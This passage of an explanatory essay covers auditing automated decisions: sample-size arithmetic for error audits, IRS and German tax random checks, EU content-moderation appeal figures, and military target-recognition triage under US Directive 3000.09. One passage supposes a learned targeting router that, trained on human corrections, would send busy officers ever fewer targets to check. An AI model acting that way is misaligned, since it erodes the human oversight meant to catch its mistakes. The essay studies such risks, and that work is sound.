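This is an example of the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the problem in medical testing, lending, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

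Under triage, the router determines which cases get a human label. In the thousand-case example, people reviewed 100 cases and the machine made 18 errors on the other 900. The reviewers' records would be the same if the machine had made 180 errors.

Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are under-represented. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this often fails with selective labels, even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions. It fails with a threshold router because no case above the threshold reached a person, which leaves none to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem is worse when the decision-maker saw information that the algorithm lacks. Its exact results require every kind of case to have had some chance of getting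 a label, which a random audit provides.

### How many cases to examine

If the machine's true error rate is p, the chance that a random audit of n cases finds no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors in n cases can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases with no errors, and to claim one below 1 in 10,000, about 30,000.

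These numbers barely depend on how many cases the machine decided, unless the sample is a large share of them. A sample of 3,000 would be enough for the roughly 98 million uploads that TikTok removed automatically in the first half of 2026. A clinic whose software clears 5,000 scans a year would have to re-read about 2,000 of them for the same assurance, so audits take proportionally less work for the largest operators.

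If auditors find five errors in 1,000 cases, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. For 98 million removals, that is about 160,000 to 1.1 million mistakes. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many cases. Small audits can miss a problem altogether. An auditor who checked 45 of the 900 machine-decided cases in the example would find none of the 18 errors about 39% of the time.

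Audits need much larger samples to detect rare errors. In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists found about two cancers in every 10,000 low-risk examinations. An audit that re-read 3,000 such examinations would have a better than even chance of finding no cancer.

Checking each group separately also multiplies the work. Showing that the error rate is under 1 in 1,000 in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 72,000 checked cases, with no errors found in any of them.

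Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose the machine makes five errors in 1,000 cases, and the auditors catch all five but also wrongly fault 2% of the correct decisions. They would report about 25 errors, five times the true number. A second, independent review of those 25 cases would take little work and remove most of the mistaken findings, but it would not find errors the auditors had missed.

### Sampling where errors are likely

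Auditors can find more errors with the same effort by sampling more heavily where they expect them. This distorts the raw error rate, but they can correct it if they know each case's chance of selection. The correction, called Horvitz-Thompson estimation, counts each error as one divided by that chance, so an error in a case with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors.

In an invented example, a machine has decided 100,000 cases and auditors have time for 1,000.

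| | Scores just above the threshold | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Cases audited | 600 | 400 |
| Chance of selection | 6% | 0.44% |
| Errors found | 30 | 1 |
| Estimated errors | 500 | 225 |

The raw error rate is 31 in 1,000, or 3.1%. Correcting for uneven sampling gives an estimate of 725 errors in 100,000 cases, or about 0.7%, but one more error among the high-scoring cases would raise that estimate to 950. Heavy sampling near the threshold finds more errors but can make the overall estimate less stable, and the machine's most confident mistakes are among the high-scoring cases. The correction fails completely if some cases have no chance of selection.

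### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined random and targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. The National Research Program picks about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within income and tax-credit groups, and examiners check them almost line by line. Operational audits target returns that look likely to understate tax, and usually cover only specific issues.

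The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. In a 2019 report, it estimated the gap at $441 billion. It also trains one of its main risk-scoring systems on the random audits but not the operational ones, so the system learns from returns that were not chosen by an earlier risk score.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both recover tax and measure the tax gap. They replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014, letting each method choose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Their own method groups returns by predicted risk, samples the riskier groups more heavily and applies the Horvitz-Thompson correction. The table shows two settings of this method. Bias is how far the average estimate of mean underpayment was from the true value, and spread is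 how much the estimates varied between repeated runs.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Weighted sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

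Weighted sampling found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, with almost no bias. But its estimates varied so much that a single one would often be less accurate than one from the highest-risk method. Its advantage is that its errors tend to cancel out over repeated audits, while the highest-risk method's 16% bias would persist, and the agency could not detect that bias without a random sample. Even choosing a tenth of returns at random cut the bias to 6.1%.

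Over half the random audits found less than $200, so many people who had done little or nothing wrong went through a detailed examination. Critics object to this burden, and Henderson and colleagues report pressure to shrink the programme. An audit of mammograms or deleted posts would be easier to justify, because staff can do it without troubling the person concerned.

### Germany's duty to sample

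German law requires random checks of automated tax decisions. The aim of its 2016 tax reform, as the federal audit court, the Bundesrechnungshof, summarised it, was for people to handle only risky returns while machines assessed the rest. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code lets tax authorities use a risk management system to judge which returns need further checks, on four conditions:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively.
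- Officials must check the matters that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to select other cases for a comprehensive examination.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The third condition lets officials bypass the router, but they need a reason to look at a particular return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by one state's audit court, explains that if the filter finds nothing, the tax office can issue an assessment without any official learning what the return contains. If the filter flags something, officials are generally supposed to deal only with the flagged points, so the system also limits what people examine in the cases it sends them.

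Rhineland-Palatinate originally selected 3% of cases at random and cut this to 2% starting with the 2018 tax year, in line with other states. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 cases, compared with 3,000 in the earlier calculation.

The sample was large enough, but officials didn't examine it properly. They checked the sampled cases no more thoroughly than others and investigated the facts in only one in five. The court looked at 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in 293, or 60%. It also counted inadequate inquiries as defects, so the 60% is not the share of wrong tax bills. On balance, tax offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, about €360 per assessment.

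This undermined the fourth condition too. The federal and state working groups that review the system rely mostly on the randomly selected cases. If an official approves an incorrect return, the statistics count it as correct, and the filter's failure to flag it appears to have been the right result. The court wanted precise rules on how thoroughly to check. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the 488 cases before it introduced training, and that they had since begun to change more assessments.

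The audit courts of Bavaria and Berlin reported similar problems. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (ORH, 2025) describes the Bavarian court's follow-up. The state's finance ministry declined to set up quality assurance teams because it had no evidence from other states that they helped. The court pointed out that only one state had such teams, so there was little evidence to find. In 2024 the ministry reported that it had covered the subject at a conference and in training, and the court accepted that the ministry had largely addressed its concerns. The follow-up contains no new measurement of how well officials examine the random cases.

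An outside body can also check the cases, so that the audit doesn't depend on the tax offices' own diligence. For Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2012 Beitrag Nr. 20* (2012), auditors re-examined 5,000 representative tax cases and compared the results with those from ten years earlier.

### Appeals in Europe

Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes under a contract or with the person's explicit consent. Lawyers dispute what "based solely on automated processing" means. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how often people use this right or how often they succeed.

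Much more information is available about social media. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Platforms may not use automation alone to decide these complaints. Article 21 lets users go to an outside dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

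According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Reversal rates differ widely between companies. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' official filings for the second half of 2025.

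| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Across the platforms that disclosed outcomes, the rate was 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. These figures include complaints about decisions people made, so they don't isolate the cases machines decided alone.

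Very few users go further. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes before outside bodies in the same six months, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. The outside bodies decided 85.5% of the completed disputes against the platforms, but much of that figure may come from cases that the platforms lost by default because they hadn't supplied the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 7,378 such default decisions in the twelve months to March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. Counting the defaults as losses for the platforms would raise the 59% to 88%.

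### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

A reversal rate depends on both how often the platform is wrong and who complains. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and their reviewers judge every complaint correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Complaints about wrongful removals | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 10,000 | 20,000 |
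| Reversal rate | 50% | 20% |

Platform B makes five times as many mistakes but has the lower reversal rate, because most of the people it wrongs don't complain. High reversal rates are equally hard to interpret. SHEIN's 93.5% rate might be high because the company removes many legitimate products, or because only sellers with strong cases complain.

The number of reversals is more useful than the rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that it gives a minimum number of errors, regardless of who complains. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, at least 4.7% were wrong by its own standards, assuming that reviewers applied the same policy to the same evidence. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it would have missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified,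 for example because staff restored posts out of goodwill. The paper, by three Meta employees, is purely theoretical.

Published figures are hard to use for such a test. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 as accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The remaining 2.4% error rate would mean about 6.2 million mistakes, but Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions.

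This doesn't prove that TikTok understated its errors, because the 97.6% covers only automated decisions, while users can also complain about other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a post. Some complaints may also concern decisions from before July. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta warn that mismatched counts are the most likely explanation for an apparent contradiction. Trujillo and colleagues also found only 169 million of TikTok's 259 million actions in the EU's public database. Outsiders can't always tell which cases a machine decided alone, either. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated.

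The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, and improve its score by granting fewer appeals. TikTok reported accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), and 91.8% for the second half, in the data that Trujillo and colleagues collected. Standard reporting templates took effect between the two, and TikTok began to count removed comments, so the drop probably reflects a change in what TikTok measured more than worse moderation.

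### Who never appeals

Some errors benefit the only person who knows about the decision. Taxpayers won't complain that a machine accepted a deduction they weren't entitled to. Travellers have no reason to appeal an automatic ETIAS decision either, since the central system can issue a permit but not refuse one. Officials will discover wrongly issued permits only if they check for them.

Other people don't know that anything went wrong. A woman whose mammogram the software has cleared can't object to a missed cancer until she has symptoms. Someone who loses a job or a loan may not know that a machine decided, or may lack the time or the language skills to complain. Agarwal and colleagues point out that groups who appeal less get less protection from any check based on appeals.

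Article 23 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counted about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months. The published totals don't show how many of the suspended people also had a genuine grievance.

When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, the harm may fall on people who never saw it or don't know they can complain. Those who do complain have mixed success. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by HateAid in which the share of successful internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed decisions to leave posts up and overturned 63% of them. The cases differ, and HateAid tested the removal of illegal content while the centre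 applies the platforms' own policies, but the gap suggests that many rejected complaints deserved another review.

### Whether an audit gives people control

Auditing a sample can correct only the errors in that sample. An auditor who reviews 45 of the 900 cases in the example will correct about one of the 18 mistakes on average. The audit would help estimate how many others there are, but it wouldn't identify them.

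People gain wider control if an audit's result changes what the system does next. Auditors might notice that the software misreads a slang word, which would let a platform restore every post it had removed for that reason. A hospital could commit to sending more scans to radiologists whenever the upper end of the estimated range for the error rate exceeds 1%. Five errors in 1,000 cases would trigger that rule, since the range reaches about 1.2%. The hospital could keep this commitment only if it had radiologists available to read the extra scans. If the audit showed that the errors had very high confidence scores, raising the confidence threshold for deferral would catch few of them, and the hospital would have to repair the software or stop using it.

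Agarwal and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the accuracy they achieved but not to set a target in advance. They describe a system in which machines decide almost every eligible item unless the law requires a person, and people have shifted from deciding cases to measuring quality. The platform controls the sample size, the definition of an error and the standard for granting appeals, and a smaller or more lenient audit makes its results look better.

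The best evidence on whether internal audits improve decisions comes from human judges. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to study the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions for nearly 15 years. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the study's main finding was that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* quotes the researchers as doubting that the programme could fix the board's long-standing quality problems.

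Audits of software might work better than audits of judges, because one change to a program affects every later case, while each judge has to learn separately. The IRS links its random audits to its selection of returns by training its risk scores on the audit results. Henderson and colleagues' replay suggests that better use of these results could recover more tax, but it didn't test the effect on live decisions. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the link formally existed, but careless examinations weakened it. Ames and Handan-Nader argue that accurate mass decision-making takes outside intervention and oversight by the people affected, as well as internal management.

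Appeals give a person authority over an individual case, and platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions as a result. That authority is weaker when the reviewer can't see the evidence or enforce the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts. Its decisions are not binding, and it still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms carry them out.

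## Military target recognition and the rule on human judgment

Nobody can appeal against a military strike before it happens, whereas a user can appeal against a deleted post and a tax office can reopen a file. Armed forces also keep most records of their targeting errors secret, so the public evidence on military triage consists mainly of design papers, tests and policy texts, and accounts of actual operations are incomplete or disputed. Two especially useful documents are a design for a router that determines how much human checking each target gets and the US directive on human judgment over the use of force.

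### Recognising a target or declining to

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and names military objects, such as tanks or missile launchers, in images from cameras, radars and other sensors. In aided target recognition, the software marks possible targets and a person judges each one. This is closer to advice than to triage, but it still affects which objects people look at. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes Maven, a Pentagon project that identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual or significant activity. Analysts may never look at an object that Maven doesn't mark.

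A target recogniser can also decline to name an object, which engineers call a non-declaration. This is a form of abstention, so Chow's reasoning applies. Suppose that firing on a harmless vehicle has a loss of 100, ignoring a real launcher has a loss of 20, and an analyst's second look always settles the question but takes time. If the probability of a launcher is p, declaring "launcher" has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), and declaring "harmless" has an expected loss of 20 × p. The software should refer the object to the analyst whenever both expected losses are greater than the loss from the delay.

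| Loss from the delay | Declares "harmless" | Asks for a second look | Declares "launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 10% | 10% to 98% | Above 98% |
| 10 | Below 50% | 50% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 17 or more | Below 83% | Never | Above 83% |

As delay becomes more dangerous, fewer cases go to people for review, until none do. A commander whose troops are under fire therefore has a reason to accept less checking than one watching a quiet border.

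### A controller that sets the level of checking

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, describes a way to automate this trade-off. Their design, from about 2022, is for a war against another large army. In recent counterinsurgency campaigns, US forces sometimes spent weeks or months on a single target. In a larger war, they might have to engage thousands a day, many of them vehicles that move or shoot back. AI could scan satellite images of a wide area in seconds and find up to thousands of possible targets, but a queue would form if an analyst had to re-inspect each one.

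US forces divide the work on such targets into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lowrance and colleagues split the "target" stage into three steps. AI could match the target with a weapon and then check for danger to civilians and friendly forces, but only a person may make the final decision to authorise the strike.

The controller determines how many of the earlier steps a person must verify. It has two inputs, the AI's confidence in its classification and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets on a dial. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, and works in three steps:

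1. It converts each input into degrees of "low", "moderate" and "high". In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and an AI confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high.
2. It applies a rule for each combination. If both inputs are low, human involvement is at its maximum, and if both are high, it is at its minimum. In the example, four of the nine rules apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.
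3. It averages the results, counting minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything else means moderate.

The example doesn't give the final average. If two of the four rules assigned moderate involvement, one minimum and one maximum, the average would be 0.5 and the target would get moderate involvement.

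| Human involvement | Steps before the final decision | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | A person verifies the result of every step | A person |
| Moderate | AI does the steps, and a person inspects a result if the classification or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold | A person |
| Minimum | AI does every step without verification | A person |

The paper contains no trial or simulation, and Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper how much time the controller would save or how many mistakes it would let through.

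The design has some clear advantages over a fixed confidence threshold. It lets a commander demand more checking in a city full of civilians than in open desert, and it could take further inputs, including the likelihood of harm to civilians. Lowrance and colleagues chose fuzzy logic because a hard cut-off treats two almost identical targets differently. However, their controller still sorts its output into three categories, with cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75, so a small change in the AI's confidence can still determine whether an analyst inspects a target.

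Under moderate involvement, a poor result from the check for danger to civilians sends the target to a person. Minimum involvement, the least supervised route, has no such threshold, so the officer who makes the final decision is the first person to examine that assessment. With only the two basic inputs, a confidently recognised tank beside a hospital would take the same route as one in an empty field unless the commander had turned the dial down.

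Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn its own routing policy by trial and error, with a reward or penalty depending on whether a human had to correct its decisions. That would introduce the selective labels problem. If officers were too busy to notice mistakes, they would make few corrections, and the controller would learn to send them even less to check.

### Whether the score is a probability

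Lowrance and colleagues interpret each confidence score as the probability that a target of that type is in the image. This assumes calibration, which modern networks often lack. The scores come from softmax, which is also less reliable when the network has never seen that kind of object.

Suppose a network classifies images only as tanks, launchers or trucks, and its raw outputs for one image are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. A second image with outputs of −6, −9 and −10 would get exactly the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. That image might show a school bus that barely resembles any of the three, but the network would still assign a 94% probability to "tank". A separate test of how unfamiliar an image is, like the one in Pearson's work on fraud, could catch some of these objects.

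A score that was accurate in testing can be badly wrong in the field if real targets are rarer there. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 90% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its alerts are right. If it then scans 100,000 vehicles, 500 of which are launchers, it flags 450 launchers and 995 other vehicles, so only 31% of its alerts are right. An engineer could correct the scores if they knew the true share of launchers, but an army at war rarely knows how many the enemy has or where they are.

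Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as half-hidden targets in winter when the network was trained on exposed ones in summer. They recommend retraining on new images, and they expect sophisticated enemies to hide their equipment and try to spoof the software. This is a harder problem than a new scanner in a hospital, because the enemy is trying to make the classifier confidently wrong. A guarantee that assumes future cases resemble past ones offers little protection against an enemy who deliberately changes them.

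The controller only routes objects that the AI has detected, so missed targets need another remedy. Lowrance and colleagues propose that analysts spot-check raw sensor data without prompts from the AI. This would amount to a random audit if the analysts chose the images at random, but it would take up time that the controller is meant to save them.

### The final human check

The design relies heavily on the officer who authorises each strike. Lowrance and colleagues call this decision a failsafe and treat it as a reason to let some targets skip earlier inspection. Whether it works as a failsafe depends partly on how long the officer has to decide. If 3,000 targets arrive evenly over 24 hours, one officer reviewing them all would have an average of 28.8 seconds for each.

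| Officers on duty at any moment | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds |
| 5 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 20 | 9 minutes 36 seconds |

These figures are optimistic, because targets come in bursts and officers have other duties. If 1,000 targets arrived at once and 20 officers spent two minutes on each, the last would wait 100 minutes, long enough for a mobile launcher to leave. Lowrance and colleagues anticipate this bottleneck and want many officers to have authority to approve strikes, and busy headquarters to pass targets to quieter ones. That would help, provided the army had enough trained officers and the receiving headquarters knew the local situation as well as the sender.

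Removing an earlier check also leaves more mistakes for the final one to catch. Suppose 5% of the 3,000 targets, or 150, are mistakes. If an analyst catches 80% of these and the officer then catches 80% of the rest, six mistaken strikes go ahead. If the targets skip the analyst, 30 go ahead, and if the officer also has to hurry and catches only half, 75 do. This assumes that the officer is as good at catching the mistakes an analyst overlooked as at catching any others. If both tend to overlook the same ones, the analyst's inspection prevents fewer mistaken strikes than these figures suggest.

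On the least supervised route, the officer reviews the AI's information and recommendations without an analyst's opinion to compare them with. Wrong answers from the AI made people less accurate in the Serengeti experiment, but those participants faced no danger or tight deadline, so the effect on an officer could be larger or smaller. Lowrance and colleagues want to study how officers and the AI interact. They also want to study whether being able to adjust the dial makes officers trust the system more, though more trust would be useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

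According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. In the early days of the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS doesn't report how long anyone spent checking a target, or whether AI had any part in selecting the school, so we can't conclude that triage failed. But a confidence score would miss this kind of error, because software can correctly recognise a building and match it to its record even when the record is wrong.

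### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

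The directive permits these weapons. According to an analysis in Lawfare, many people wrongly believe it bans some of them, when it only sets out which systems need an additional review. In that review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Several kinds of system are exempt, including weapons that defend a base or a ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack, provided an operator supervises them and they select only objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets. The directive thus allows for situations where people may not have time to approve every shot, but it limits that exemption to defence.

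A Pentagon official gave NOTUS a different account, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's policy section requires appropriate human judgment, but not an operator in the loop. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention can meet that standard if the reviewing officials agree. The official may have been describing current practice, which can change without any change to the directive.

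The Army War College controller would probably not need the senior review, because a person authorises every strike. It might also fall outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The controller sorts images and passes targets to an officer, but doesn't fire anything. If the army treated it as part of a weapon, the general duties on testing, design and human judgment would apply.

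### Could a threshold set in advance comply?

If the army went further and let software authorise strikes by itself above a confidence threshold, the system would be an autonomous weapon under the directive's test. The senior officials would then have to decide whether the person who set the threshold had exercised enough judgment. The directive's other requirements suggest what they should ask for.

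Systems must work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A threshold should be judged by the error rate among targets that score above it, because the classifier's average accuracy also includes targets that people would check. By the arithmetic for audits, supporting a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000 requires testing about 3,000 targets above the threshold with no errors. The claim would hold only for the kinds of terrain, weather and deception in the test.

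A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is a deferral rule triggered by leaving the agreed limits, regardless of the confidence score. A confidence threshold would therefore need an expiry time and a boundary. If a commander accepts a high risk of error for six hours in open country and the enemy's trucks then drive into a town, the software should return the decision to a person, even if it identifies the trucks with 99% confidence.

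The people who operate the weapon have to understand it. Lowrance and colleagues point out that commanders wouldn't find it intuitive to express acceptable risk as a confidence threshold, and their dial is meant to solve this. But a commander who sets the dial to 70 can't tell from that number how many mistakes to expect. The display would be more informative if it showed, based on test results, that the system would misidentify about 20 of every 1,000 targets at that setting. A commander choosing between 20 and 50 such mistakes would recognisably be exercising judgment, and there would be a clear record of how many mistakes the commander accepted.

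Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or targets require a new review if they go beyond what the officials approved. Turning a dial during a battle could have as large an effect as new software, so the officials would have to approve the dial's whole range, including its most permissive setting, or lock part of it.

Meeting all these conditions wouldn't settle what "appropriate" means. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Judgment "over the use of force" could refer to each strike or to an operation as a whole. On the second reading, a commander who has studied the test results and set a threshold for one battle has exercised that judgment. The directive doesn't exclude this reading and sets no minimum amount of human attention for each target, which makes it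 mainly a rule about who must review a weapon and how they must test it.

It is also unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. GAO surveyed officials from ten of 378 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would notice when changing conditions made a threshold unreliable.

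### Revising the rule

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Tan (2026) described the update as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have written one without releasing it.

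Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war, and asked the Pentagon what it was considering. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He said the existing text could adapt to new technology and the military would want reliable weapons in any case. He still thought Congress could help by writing the central role of people into law, so that a later administration couldn't remove it with a memorandum.

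The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang lists what the draft would require of a weapon:

- People can supervise it and can intervene or stop it.
- It has fail-safe mechanisms that let them take manual control.
- It gives them adequate data to monitor it.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The records would be particularly useful under triage, because investigators could learn why no one had inspected a target. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and would forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate provision would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects its personnel's skills, a concern that also arises for radiologists. Testing would be done by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

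NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, while Liang presents the list as an attempt to do so. Both descriptions are fair. The list covers what the machine must let an officer do, but an officer with 29 seconds per target could have all of these powers and no time to use them. A workload limit, such as a maximum number of authorisations per officer per hour, would address the lack of time more directly.

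The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the bill on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The June draft shows what the Senate committee wanted and is not the final law.

Other policies are moving towards more automation. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon has updated its targeting doctrine and expects AI to have a larger role. This is a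 second-hand account of an internal document, so it is weak evidence about what the doctrine permits.

International wording is even looser. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both countries could honour such an agreement while machines selected individual targets, because a general who sets a threshold once a month is involved in every decision that follows.

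### Whether the software is the weapon

Bondar and Mande want the revised directive to cover targeting software. The existing test depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, but officials still tend to apply it to drones and munitions. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine what to strike and when, and they expect it to do so soon without an operator. They argue that by the directive's own logic, software that selects and engages targets is an autonomous weapon, whichever drone carries out the strike. If the rule covers only the drone, the department's testing and accountability requirements don't apply to the software that makes the lethal decision.

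The main example is Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drone and coordinates them through software called Delta. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, which supports the claim that such software is central to modern war. The example is weaker evidence that the software decides whether to attack, because by the same account a typical strike by a single small drone involves three to six people, including a commander who makes that decision. CSIS is also inconsistent about how far autonomy has come, stating first that nobody has fielded a fully autonomous drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

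Bondar and Mande want the US to experiment with autonomy now and to build one system that coordinates drones from every service. They see a wider definition as a way to get the software properly tested during this work, not to slow automation.

Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need an update but not an overhaul. Bondar and Mande also want an updated definition, so the open question is how broad it should be. Their CSIS proposal would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". One practical argument for a narrower definition is that this wording could cover a program that schedules ammunition deliveries, and senior officials who had to review every such program would have less time for the dangerous ones.

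Their formal definition, by contrast, is too narrow, because it covers only software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Army War College controller would fall outside it because an officer authorises each strike, even if that officer has half a minute and sees only what the AI has prepared. A narrower amendment could cover this case by applying the directive's duties on testing, transparency and monitoring to any software that determines whether a person checks a target, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

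## Legal and philosophical arguments about who decides

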